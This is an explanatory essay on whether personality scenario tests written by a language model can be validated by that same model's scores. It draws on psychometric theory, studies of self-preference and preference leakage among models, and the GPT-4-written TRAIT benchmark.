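# Validity of AI-written scenario tests of personality when the author is also the model tested

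## Scenario tests of personality and what makes a test valid

A situational judgment test, or SJT, describes short situations and asks the respondent what they would do, or what they would advise someone else to do. Psychologists use SJTs to measure personality traits, including the Big Five: neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Good scenarios take experts a long time to write, and in recent years researchers have used large language models to do much of the writing. Researchers also give these tests to language models, record the models' choices and report a personality profile.

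Sometimes the model that wrote the test items, the author model, also takes the test. Anyone interpreting its profile then has to ask how much of the score comes from a trait and how much from having written the items. Answering that question requires some terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Most of these terms date from the 1950s, and psychologists developed them for testing people.

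### One item and its key

An item is one question of a test. In 2018 Mussel and colleagues published a German SJT of personality, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models*, who had GPT models write tests of the same kind, give one of its items in English. The respondent imagines giving a talk to colleagues from their own department. Partway through, two of the colleagues start to laugh and whisper to each other. The respondent picks one of four reactions:

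- A: wonder whether the last remark was funny, and glance down to see that their clothes are in order
- B: lose the thread and have to look at the notes
- C: carry on with the talk
- D: stop briefly and ask the two whether something was hard to follow

The scoring key is the rule that turns choices into points. Here A and B earn 1 point, and C and D earn 0. The trait is self-consciousness, a facet (narrower component) of neuroticism. The full test has 110 items, with 22 for each of five facets, one from each of the Big Five traits. Every item has two options for the high end of the facet and two for the low end, so a facet score runs from 0 to 22.

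The key scores option D as a sign of low self-consciousness, but this is a hypothesis, since a speaker might ask that question because the laughter had rattled them. The test's authors judged this case to be rarer, and only evidence from respondents can show whether they were right.

The older format is a statement such as "I am talkative", which the respondent rates on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement (a Likert scale). To answer, a person has to sum up their own conduct over years and across settings, and the flattering answer is often easy to spot. A scenario specifies the setting, so the answer reflects both trait and circumstances, as behaviour does in life. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on people in which situational judgment tests (SJTs) were harder to fake than Likert scales, less open to socially desirable answers, less tiring and more engaging, with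 a smaller disadvantage for minority groups. Scenarios appeal for a different reason when testing a language model, which has no years of conduct to sum up but can make a choice on the spot. That choice is still between sentences, and neither people nor models face the actual situation.

Scenario tests take a lot of work to write. Experts have to collect telling incidents, draft the situations and find response options that are all plausible, so a model that can produce dozens of drafts in minutes is appealing. Models are also used to write items for many tests other than personality tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models (standard sets of tasks for comparing them) and found that 31.2% took at least some of their items from language models.

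### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

A construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as a postulated attribute of people that test performance presumably reflects. Self-consciousness, for example, is postulated because nobody observes it directly, only behavior such as losing a train of thought, looking down or choosing option A on a test.

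Reliability is the consistency of scores across items, occasions or wordings, whatever the scores measure. For consistency across items the usual index is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it depends on two quantities, the number of items $k$ and the mean correlation $r$ between pairs of items:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Two items correlate when respondents who score high on one also tend to score high on the other. For 8 items with a low mean correlation of 0.2, the numerator is 1.6 and the denominator is 2.4, so alpha is about 0.67. With 22 items and the same mean correlation, alpha rises to about 0.85, even though the items are no better.

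A high alpha does not show what a test measures, because neither quantity in the formula refers to a trait. Anything that pushes a respondent's answers in the same direction across items will raise $r$. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of reasoning about data whose scores depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", regardless of what the item asked. An SJT could have the same fault if its high-scoring options happened to be the longest ones. Respondents who prefer long answers would then score high throughout, which would produce a high alpha.

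Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined attempts to extract general capabilities from the correlations between benchmark scores. Larger language models do better on most benchmarks, so the scores correlate, and the "capabilities" that standard statistical models extract are often proxies for model size.

Too much consistency between items can make a test less valid. Twenty-two rewordings of the scenario about laughing colleagues would agree with one another almost perfectly, but they would miss almost all the other situations in which people feel self-conscious. Cronbach and Meehl therefore count high correlations between items as evidence that a test is valid only where the theory of the trait predicts them.

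Alpha also depends on who takes the test. One model answering once yields no correlations between items, so a researcher needs answers from many people, many models, or one model under many persona prompts (instructions to answer as someone with a given trait or life history). The result applies to that set of respondents.

### The kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. The 2014 edition of the American testing standards, which *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Advance Hypothesis-Driven Scale Validation* (Austin et al., 2025) takes as its starting point, also applies validity to interpretations of scores. The same test may therefore support a conclusion about people but not the matching conclusion about language models.

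Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence for validity. Content validity concerns whether the items represent the construct, and experts usually judge it by reading them. A test of self-consciousness with only office scenes would have poor content validity, however well each scene was written. Face validity is a weaker notion, meaning that the test looks right at first sight. Criterion validity is how well scores predict a separately measured outcome, such as observers' ratings of nervousness during real talks. The criterion may also be flawed. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist whose ratings of "compulsive rigidity" serve as the standard for a new test. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A rating made on that basis is no better a sample of the trait than the test it is supposed to check.

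Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is low agreement between measures of different constructs. Austin and colleagues give the example of a scale of truthful communication by Reynolds and colleagues, who predicted its correlations with 32 other measures before collecting data. They expected correlations of 0.58 with a measure of honesty, 0.10 with openness and −0.48 with a measure of habitual bullshitting. The observed correlations among 525 participants were 0.61, 0.00 and −0.45. A correlation of 0.60 with openness would have cast doubt on the scale's discriminant validity, even with the same correlation with honesty.

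Few researchers commit to numbers like this beforehand. According to Austin and colleagues, the standard practice is to look over the correlations afterwards and declare that they fit expectations. The problem is worse in research on language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting authors' arguments for their own designs.

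### Three accounts of what validity is

Psychologists have given several accounts of what these kinds of evidence show, and three are directly relevant to tests written by machines.

Cronbach and Meehl place a construct in a "nomological network" of expected relations, which links it to other constructs and, at some points, to things that anyone can observe. To validate a test is to derive predictions from the network and check them against the scores. In their example, test X is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation would also be expected if X measured academic ambition. But X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These further results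 weaken the ambition interpretation and support the anxiety interpretation, which they could have contradicted.

The network can also include experimental results. For example, if coaching raises pupils' scores on a mental test, the test may still be a good measure of intellectual functioning if their schoolwork improves too, but it is a poor one if only the scores improve.

This account has two weaknesses, both of which its authors acknowledge. When a predicted correlation fails to appear, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone. People who hold different networks also can't share a validation: if one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same data may persuade only one of them. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that in practice psychologists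 adopted the term "construct validity" but mostly did not do the work it requires, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish reliability from validity by how independent the methods of measurement are. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. The two lie on one continuum, since independence comes in degrees. Every test combines a trait with a method, so part of each score comes from features of the method, such as the response format, the rater or the style of the questions. To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table,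 the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Campbell and Fiske then apply four criteria. Measures of the same trait by different methods should have a correlation clearly above zero. That correlation should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. The traits should also relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

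Real data often fail, as in the 1934 results that Campbell and Fiske reprint. Schoolchildren rated their peers on several traits and also took a word-association test for the same traits. Two of the traits are enough to show the problem. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Courtesy, peers | Honesty, peers | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peers | (0.82) | | | |
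| Honesty, peers | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Peer ratings of courtesy are reliable, at 0.82, but they correlate 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty and only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test. Courtesy on the word test correlates just as strongly with peer-rated honesty. The children seem to have recorded how much they liked or disliked each classmate overall. The word test's low reliability reduces the correlations between the two methods, so the table alone is not enough to show that the peer ratings are invalid. Still, a researcher who had collected only the peer ratings would have seen consistent scores and no sign of a problem.

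The causal account is the strictest. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other measures are not part of the definition. Suppose that scores on the test with the laughing colleagues depend only on fear of public speaking. In most groups that fear presumably goes along with self-consciousness, so the test might pass every correlational check anyone ran. It would still not measure self-consciousness, because self-consciousness would not cause the differences in scores. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study the process that leads from the attribute to the response.

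That demand is hard to meet, because psychologists can rarely show directly that a trait exists as a cause. In practice, the accounts differ more over how to define validity than over what evidence to collect. Cronbach and Meehl already recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, since pupils may do badly on a supposed mathematics test because they have trouble reading the questions. The causal account adds that a correlation supports a test only to the extent that it makes other causes of the scores unlikely.

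### What "personality" can mean for a language model

All of these accounts assume there is an attribute to measure, and it is not at all clear what that would be in a language model. Researchers disagree about what trait words mean even when they describe people. In his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom (2003) separates several readings. For a realist, extraversion exists independently of any test and causes what people do. For an operationalist, the word means only the procedure that produces the score. On a third reading, the word gets its meaning from its place in a network of other concepts.

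On the most modest usable reading, a model's personality is a stable pattern in its responses. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for constructs of this sort, which they called inductive summaries. Such a construct groups observed behaviours and predicts that others not yet observed will fit the same pattern, without positing a hidden entity. "High in agreeableness" would then mean that the model makes accommodating choices across many situations, wordings and orders of the options, and will continue to do so in situations that nobody has tried yet. This claim implies nothing about feelings or experience, and it is worth testing because it could turn out to be false.

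However, a stable pattern of responses is not enough to establish a trait, since a steady preference for the longest option is also stable. Campbell and Fiske observed that the line between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose, as the tendency to say yes is a nuisance in one study and the object of interest in another. A researcher who calls a pattern agreeableness must therefore show that it persists when option length and phrasing vary, and that it extends to behaviour outside the test format. Kearns warns against assuming from the outset that the behaviour of language models matches intuitions about human behaviour. A person who chooses to placate an angry neighbour on paper may also be patient in traffic, but whether a model's test answers are linked to its other behaviour in this way is an open empirical question.

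A test that has worked well with people will not necessarily work with language models. A test has measurement invariance when it relates to its construct in the same way in two groups. Psychologists check for this between groups such as speakers of two languages, who differ from each other much less than people differ from language models.

The behavioural reading is compatible with the network account and with Campbell and Fiske's matrix, since both work with patterns among observations. It fits the causal account badly, because a summary of responses cannot cause those responses. A researcher who wants to say that agreeableness produces a model's choices needs to make the stronger claim that training or a prompt has set something inside the model that influences its answers across situations, and needs evidence for that claim beyond the answers themselves.

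## Why a model's own scores cannot validate a test it wrote

A common way to check a personality test on a language model is to have the model answer as, for example, a very agreeable person and then as a very disagreeable one. The test appears to pass if the first persona scores much higher on agreeableness than the second. *MindShift* (2025), a study of how models react to psychological prompts, describes this kind of prompting as a frequent way to make sure a test measures the intended trait. Researchers also ran a persona check on TRAIT, a scenario test that GPT-4 wrote and later took.

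Whether that result counts for anything depends on how a bad test would have done. An observation supports the claim that a test is valid only if the same observation would be less likely with an invalid test. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds, with $E$ for the observation:

$$\frac{P(\text{valid}\mid E)}{P(\text{invalid}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{valid})}{P(\text{invalid})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{valid})}{P(E\mid \text{invalid})}$$

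The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the observation does not change the odds. Even a perfect score by the author model can have a ratio of 1, or close to 1.

### An invented test with 20 wrong keys

A hypothetical test of agreeableness has 100 items with two options each, and its key gives 1 point for one option and 0 for the other. The author model's concept of agreeableness is partly wrong because it counts blunt criticism of a friend's plans as a form of kindness. The key therefore gives the point to the disagreeable option in the 20 items that depend on how such criticism is classified.

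Suppose a researcher tells the author model to act as a highly agreeable person. On every item, it picks the option it judges agreeable, which is also the option it keyed as agreeable, so it scores 100. When told to act as a disagreeable person, it scores 0. An independent respondent who understands the trait and follows the same instructions scores 80 when acting agreeable, because it gets the point on the 80 sound items but not on the other 20. When acting disagreeable, it gets the point only on those 20 items, so it scores 20.

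| Items with a wrong key | Author model, acting high / low | Independent respondent, acting high / low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 20 | 100 / 0 | 80 / 20 |
| 50 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
| 100 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |

In the bottom row, the test measures the opposite of agreeableness, yet the author model still gets perfect scores. With $m$ wrong keys, the gap between the independent respondent's two scores is $100 - 2m$, but the author's gap is always 100, so a researcher cannot use the author's scores to work out which row describes the test.

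Careless mistakes do not make the author's own scores a valid check. If both respondents slip on 5% of items, the author scores about 95 when acting high on the trait, whether the key is sound or 20 items are keyed wrongly. The independent respondent scores about 95 with the sound key and 77 with the flawed one.

A result of 80 and 20 from the independent respondent could also mean that the key is right and the respondent misunderstood 20 items, so one outside respondent can reveal a disagreement but can't show whether the key or the respondent is wrong. A result of 100 and 0 would show that the key is right but wouldn't reveal other faults, such as scenes that all take place in offices or high-scoring options that anyone could spot by their tone.

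Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that asking a model to describe how a highly conscientious person would plan a week mostly measures how well the model follows instructions. The same is true of a persona prompt that names the trait. It shows that the model can find the options that the author model chose to match the trait's name.

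The example assumes a model that always agrees with itself, but the advantage survives when the model wavers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied models that write benchmarks and proved a general result about labels, the answers that a key counts as correct. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ picks option $y$ on some item. If the model labels the item and later answers it, each time by an independent draw from these probabilities, its chance of matching its own label is $\sum_y p_i(y)^2$. Call the average of this over $n$ models $E_1$. Let $E_2$ be the average over all pairs of a labelling model and an answering model, including the pairs in which the two are the same. Then

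$$E_1 - E_2 = \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_{y}\left[p_i(y) - p_j(y)\right]^2 \ge 0$$

Suppose one model picks option A 90% of the time and another picks it 30% of the time, with option B as the only alternative. They match their own labels 82% and 58% of the time, so $E_1$ is 70%. They match each other's labels only 34% of the time, and $E_2$ is 52%. The formula does not include the correct answer. On average, models do better on their own labels merely because they differ from one another.

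This result holds on average, but a single hesitant model can score higher on another model's labels than on its own. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time matches its own labels 52% of the time, but it would match a key that is always A 60% of the time. The proof also concerns tests with correct answers, which personality tests normally lack. A persona prompt supplies them, however, because the keyed option becomes the correct answer once the model is told to act agreeable. In Yuan and colleagues' ability tests, the largest part of a model's advantage came from repeating its own wrong labels.

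### Agreement between two tests by one author

Agreement between two tests of the same trait does not establish convergent validity if the author model wrote both. The tests share an author as well as a trait, and either could explain the agreement.

Psychologists usually write a test score as a weighted sum of its causes. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, use the simplest version, in which the score is a loading times the trait, plus error. Adding one more cause gives

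$$X = aT + bA + e$$

Here $T$ is the trait, $A$ is an authorship factor and $e$ is error specific to the test. We assume that the three are uncorrelated and that $X$, $T$ and $A$ each have variance 1, so the loading $a$ is the score's correlation with the trait and $b$ is its correlation with the authorship factor.

Suppose that both tests load 0.3 on the trait and 0.8 on authorship. Errors on different tests are unrelated, so only the shared causes contribute to the correlation:

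$$r_{12} = a_1a_2 + b_1b_2 = 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73$$

Nearly nine tenths of the 0.73 correlation between the two tests comes from authorship, and the trait accounts for only 9% of the variance in either test. Most researchers would be happy with a correlation that high between two measures of one trait.

If an unrelated author writes a third test with a trait loading of 0.6, it shares no authorship factor with the first two, so it correlates with each of them at only $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. The third test is by far the best measure of the trait, but a researcher who sees one correlation of 0.73 and two of 0.18 will be tempted to discard it.

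The figure of 0.73 can't reveal its own origin, because two tests with trait loadings of about 0.85 and no authorship factor at all would correlate just as highly. Tests by more authors can help. Suppose a fourth test, by a third unrelated author, has a trait loading of 0.5. It correlates 0.15 with the first test and 0.30 with the third. Under the same assumptions, the first test's trait loading follows from three correlations between tests by three different authors:

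$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{13}\,r_{14}}{r_{34}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.15}{0.30}} = 0.3$$

This works only if the authors are unrelated. Campbell and Fiske required different methods for the same reason, and here the author counts as part of the method.

### Many respondents and one respondent many times

A correlation describes differences between respondents, so the authorship factor must be something on which respondents differ. It is how much a respondent shares the habits the author put into the items. If the author model tends to write the agreeable options as balanced, careful sentences, respondents drawn to such sentences will score high on both of its tests, however agreeable they are. The author model presumably scores near the top on this factor, as do closely related models. People can vary on it too, because some like such prose more than others do.

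By the same equation, if the author model is two standard deviations above the average respondent on the authorship factor, a loading of 0.8 raises its score by 1.6 standard deviations, which is its self-authorship effect. A real lead of two standard deviations on the trait would raise its score by only 0.6.

If every respondent had the same amount of the authorship factor, the factor would not affect correlations. When a researcher runs a single model a thousand times, both the trait $T$ and the authorship factor $A$ are constant, and scores vary only because the model picks its words with some randomness. The runs can estimate that model's average score precisely, but they cannot show how scores relate to the trait. Lin calls it pseudoreplication to analyse these responses as if they came from separate participants, and compares it to counting one reader of 40 sentences as 40 readers. With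 fewer than about five independent models, he would treat comparisons as descriptions of those models only.

Sühr and colleagues tested whether answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to a standard Big Five questionnaire, the BFI-2, have the five-factor structure found in people. Without persona prompts, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even when the researchers increased the randomness. With personas, the answers varied enough, but none of the models' answers had the human structure. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on whether a model is an individual or a population from which each prompt draws one member.

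Persona prompts produce a spread of scores, but if the author model plays all the personas, they share one idea of the trait. In the invented example, a thousand personas played by the model would all count blunt criticism as kindness, so the 20 wrong items would correlate strongly with the 80 sound ones and Cronbach's alpha would be high. Persona data can make a test look better than it is even when the model tested didn't write it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) collected about 65,000 synthetic questionnaires from 37 models on three established organisational instruments, and found that model answers made internal consistency look better than the human data warranted.

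### What an author's own scores can show

An author model's scores can still show repeatability, if they hardly change over twenty fresh sessions with the options reordered and the situations reworded. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) concludes from earlier research that models' answers to personality items are stable enough to score, but it does not conclude that the scores mean what they would for a person. Lin adds that very high consistency is itself suspicious, because a model may be fitting its answers to a coherent story instead of responding to each item separately.

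A model's scores on a test it wrote can also expose a fault, because models do not always agree with themselves. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (two words that almost rhyme). In a separate query, they asked the same model whether what it had written was an example. They scored the mismatches on a scale where 0 meant none and 1 meant as many as random answering would give, which is half the time. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, so in the worst case a model contradicted itself about 32 times in 100.

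So an author model could fail its own test, and a failure would be informative. If it plays an agreeable persona and scores 60, either the items are ambiguous, the key contains errors, or the model can't keep to the persona. As with a failed correlation, the score alone does not show which. Researchers should not treat the model's score as a measure of agreeableness until they have found the cause.

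We learn much less from a pass. It makes clerical errors unlikely, such as a program swapping the option letters after the model wrote the key, because the author model's answers would then fail to match the key, just as an outsider's would. It does not detect an error that the model makes both as author and as respondent.

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the key is sound, that it has clerical errors, or that it reflects a mistaken idea of the trait. If the author model passes, the researcher can rule out clerical errors, and the probability that the key is sound rises from one third to one half. More passes by the same model leave it at one half, because the model would get the same scores whether the key is sound or reflects a mistaken idea of the trait. A clear failure by a respondent known to follow personas well would reduce the probability of a sound key to nearly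 zero.

### Degrees of sameness

Most models that take a test fall between the two cases discussed so far, the author itself and a complete outsider. The closest case is the same checkpoint, meaning the same fixed set of trained weights. Models with the same product name may be different checkpoints, since companies update models without renaming them. Lin mentions that GPT-4's performance shifted markedly between its March and June 2023 versions. Other respondents belong to the author's family, as newer, older or smaller versions from the same company. Still others come from a different company but were trained on text that the author model wrote.

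*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these relations matter when models judge one another. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each answer 30,000 prompts and trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. Judge models then compared the two resulting "students". The preference leakage score is how far a judge's preference rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and the other judge prefers that student in 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. In further runs, the researchers varied the relation between the judge and the model that had written the training answers.

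| Relation of the writing model to the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writing model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

A model trained on the judge's outputs was almost as close to the judge as the judge was to itself, and much closer than a sibling from the same company. In a personality test, a respondent from a different brand might therefore be nearly as compromised as the model that wrote the test. Companies often don't disclose their training data, so outsiders may be unable to check. The evidence is indirect, though, because judging answers is a different task from taking a test. The figures also come from only one pair of writing models and one kind of student model. When the researchers paired GPT-4o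 with Llama 3.3 instead, the score for the same model was about zero.

In *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative writing that mixes languages, one of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, favoured texts by other models in its family about as much as its own. Relative to human ratings, it favoured its own texts over those from other families by 0.450 points and its siblings' texts by 0.522. The difference between the two was well within the margin of error. Replacing the author with another model from the same family would not have reduced the bias there.

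Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models' errors coincided more often when they shared a company or architecture, and also when they were more accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both erred, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

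Suppose the outside respondent in the invented test shares the author's mistaken idea on 12 of the 20 bad items. It then scores 92 and 8 instead of 80 and 20, and the fault looks like noise. Shared errors also spoil the calculation of trait loadings from tests by several authors. If the authorship factors of two tests correlate at $c$, the correlation between the tests includes the term $b_1b_2c$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the authorship loadings. With loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 and $c = 0.5$, this term adds 0.24 to the 0.18 that the trait contributes.

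Changing the model may also fail to remove a problem because the problem can be common to all language models. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) studied synthetic surveys in which one model writes an answer as a simulated person and then converts that answer into a number on a scale. He argues that agreement between the two steps shows only that the model's outputs are consistent with each other. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its own text, its errors had about a quarter of the variance of those from a separate method based on text similarity (0.21 against 0.87). But the variance was nearly as small when GPT-4o rated Claude's text, so low variance in a model's ratings of its own text need not come from self-rating. Low variance is also not a flaw in itself, and direct ratings by both models were more accurate than the similarity method.

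### Three objections

A model can repeat the mistakes it made in a test even in a fresh conversation, where it has no memory of writing the test. Starting a new session is sensible, since it stops the model from copying a key that is still in its context, but nothing in the invented example relies on memory. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and puts it in a quiz will still answer "Sydney" after forgetting that they wrote the quiz. The model's weights carry the equivalent of such a belief from one session to the next.

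Some evidence suggests that models can favour related text without recognising it. Li, Sun and colleagues asked judges to identify text written by their own student models. The judges did no better than guessing, and several did worse, even though most of them favoured that text when comparing answers. The text did carry traces of its source, because a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three students had written it 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers in a different style but kept the content, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Having an outsider rewrite a test may therefore remove part of its author's advantage, but changing the style can't correct errors in the scoring key.

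A personality test written by a psychologist can be valid for people because it is checked on people other than its author. Several hundred respond, and the researcher compares their scores with ratings by friends or with later conduct. A model that takes a test it wrote is like a psychologist who takes their own questionnaire and offers the result as evidence that it works. People also have an advantage on tests they wrote themselves, according to research on student-written exams that Yuan and colleagues cite. Even with other respondents, human tests can have a similar problem, because psychologists and their respondents often share a culture, and with it some mistaken ideas about a trait. A test can therefore pass in one country and fail in another. This is a reason to vary the respondents, whether they are people or models.

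Shared authorship does not prove a test invalid, since a likelihood ratio of 1 neither raises nor lowers the odds that the test is valid. It also doesn't always distort results. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs, checked one task using data from either OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1. If models had an advantage on data from their own family, GPT-4o should have lost more than DeepSeek-V3 when the data changed from o3's to DeepSeek-R1's. Both models lost 10 to 12 points, and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on both versions. In *CSWBench*, removing each judge's verdicts on its own texts did not change the ranking of the twelve models. Measuring the effect in a given case requires experiments that compare a model's results on its own items with its results on items by others.

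Even the flawed test in the example has 80 good items. Independent respondents who understand agreeableness would consistently disagree with the key on the other 20, and the researcher could then reverse the key on those items and keep all 100.

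## TRAIT, a test written by GPT-4 and then given to GPT-4

TRAIT is a personality test for language models with 8,000 scenario items, all written by GPT-4. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* and gave it to nine models, including GPT-4. It has 1,000 items for each of eight traits: the Big Five and the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation of others), narcissism and psychopathy.

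Lee and colleagues wanted scenarios because language models often refuse to fill in questionnaires meant for people, typically replying that an AI has no personal experiences. They treat personality as a pattern in a model's output and make no claim about an inner cause.

### From a questionnaire statement to four options

TRAIT began with 71 statements written by psychologists, 44 from the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and 27 from the Short Dark Triad (SD-3). The table shows one statement about extraversion at each stage of the process, in the shortened form Lee and colleagues print.

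| Step | Who did it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Write a questionnaire statement | Psychologists | "I'm outgoing and sociable." |
| Expand it into more specific descriptions | GPT-4 | "I prefer sociable hobbies to quiet, solitary ones." |
| Draw 20 everyday events from ATOMIC10X | Lee and colleagues, at random | "PersonX walks", among others |
| Pick the five events that best fit the description | GPT-4 | "PersonX walks", among others |
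| Turn each event into a situation and a question | GPT-4 | Walking clears the user's mind, but with friends along it is social and no longer peaceful. What should the user do? |
| Write two high and two low options | GPT-4 | A: start walking alone. B: keep the walks social. C: take up a quiet, solitary hobby. D: invite a new friend to a mindfulness class. |

TRAIT covers eight traits, with 200 descriptions for each trait and five scenarios for each description, for a total of 8,000 items. ATOMIC10X is a graph of 6.45 million entries about everyday life, such as that two people who argue may want to avoid each other. West and colleagues had distilled it from a general-purpose language model in 2022, so this input to the test was not written by people either.

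The scoring key came from the same step as the options. The prompt told GPT-4 to write two options that someone high in the trait might choose and two that someone low in it might choose. *Dataset Card for TRAIT Benchmark* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes data files that store the four texts under names such as "response_high1" and "response_low1". The key therefore records the trait level each option was written to show. If GPT-4's concept of a trait was wrong, the error went into both the option and the key.

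The key for the walking item is debatable. B and D evidently count as high extraversion, and recommending a walk alone counts as low. But the user has explained that walks clear their mind and that company spoils this, so a respondent who recommends walking alone may only be paying attention to what the user wants. In all TRAIT items, as in this one, the model advises someone else and does not report what it would do itself.

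Lee and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, but they do not say which version wrote the items. The model that wrote the test and the model that took it may be the same checkpoint or two closely related ones, and that difference mattered a good deal in the experiments on judge models.

### Facet labels, refusals and stability

To assess content validity, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, assign each item to a facet from a list based on the psychological literature. Agreeableness has six facets, including trust, altruism and modesty. They then computed three indices of how evenly the items were spread. One of them is

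$$J = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln S}$$

where $S$ is the number of facets and $p_i$ is the share of items with facet $i$. If GPT-4o gives each of six facets the same share, $J$ is 1. If it assigns half the items to altruism and a tenth to each of the other five, $J$ falls to 0.84.

TRAIT's combined diversity score was 71.9 for the Big Five, against 61.1 for a baseline of machine-written yes-or-no questions from Anthropic. This suggests that TRAIT's items aren't confined to a narrow part of each trait. It doesn't show that the items measure the facets, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the labels are right. GPT-4o is likely to share GPT-4's idea of altruism, which a human expert could have disagreed with.

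Models refuse far fewer TRAIT items than BFI items, and the difference has little to do with who wrote the test. When eight models answered freely, they refused an average of 53.9% of BFI items and 3.1% of TRAIT's Big Five items. In multiple-choice form, the rates were 30.8% and 0.0%. A model can recommend a quiet hobby without claiming to have a personality, so it has little reason to refuse. Researchers therefore get nearly complete data, though this doesn't establish what the data mean.

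Lee and colleagues assessed reliability with sensitivity rates, which measure how often a model's answer moved between the high and low levels after a change that should not matter. Swapping the positions of the high and low options changed 33.5% of answers to TRAIT's Big Five items. A respondent choosing at random would change half of them, so models were responding to the content, but not very consistently. Reversing the scale on the BFI changed 62.0% of answers. Rewording, however, changed slightly more answers on TRAIT (24.5%) than on the BFI (22.9%).

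Models also answered differently across the five scenarios based on the same description. For extraversion, their answers split three to two in 53.1% of cases and were all the same in 13.9%. Five tosses of a fair coin would split three to two 62.5% of the time and all land the same way 6.3% of the time. Lee and colleagues take the variation as a sign that behaviour depends on context, as it does in people. It could also come from noise or from items that measure different things, and repeating each scenario in several wordings would help to distinguish these explanations.

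### Persona shifts in eight other models

Lee and colleagues call their persona check "internal validity." They told each model that it was an assistant with, for example, high or low extraversion, and recorded whether its score moved in the right direction. On TRAIT, it did so in 77.5% of cases for the Big Five and 83.3% for the Dark Triad, compared with 45.0% on the BFI and 33.3% on the SD-3.

These percentages count cases and leave out the size of the shift. If a case is one model told to be high or low on one trait, eight models and five traits make 80 cases, and 77.5% of them is 62. A model whose score rises from 50 to 51 counts as much as one whose score rises from 50 to 95. A key can therefore contain many errors without lowering the percentage. If the outside respondent's ordinary score were 50, the scores of 80 and 20 on the invented test with 20 wrong keys would both count as successes,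 the same result as with a perfect key.

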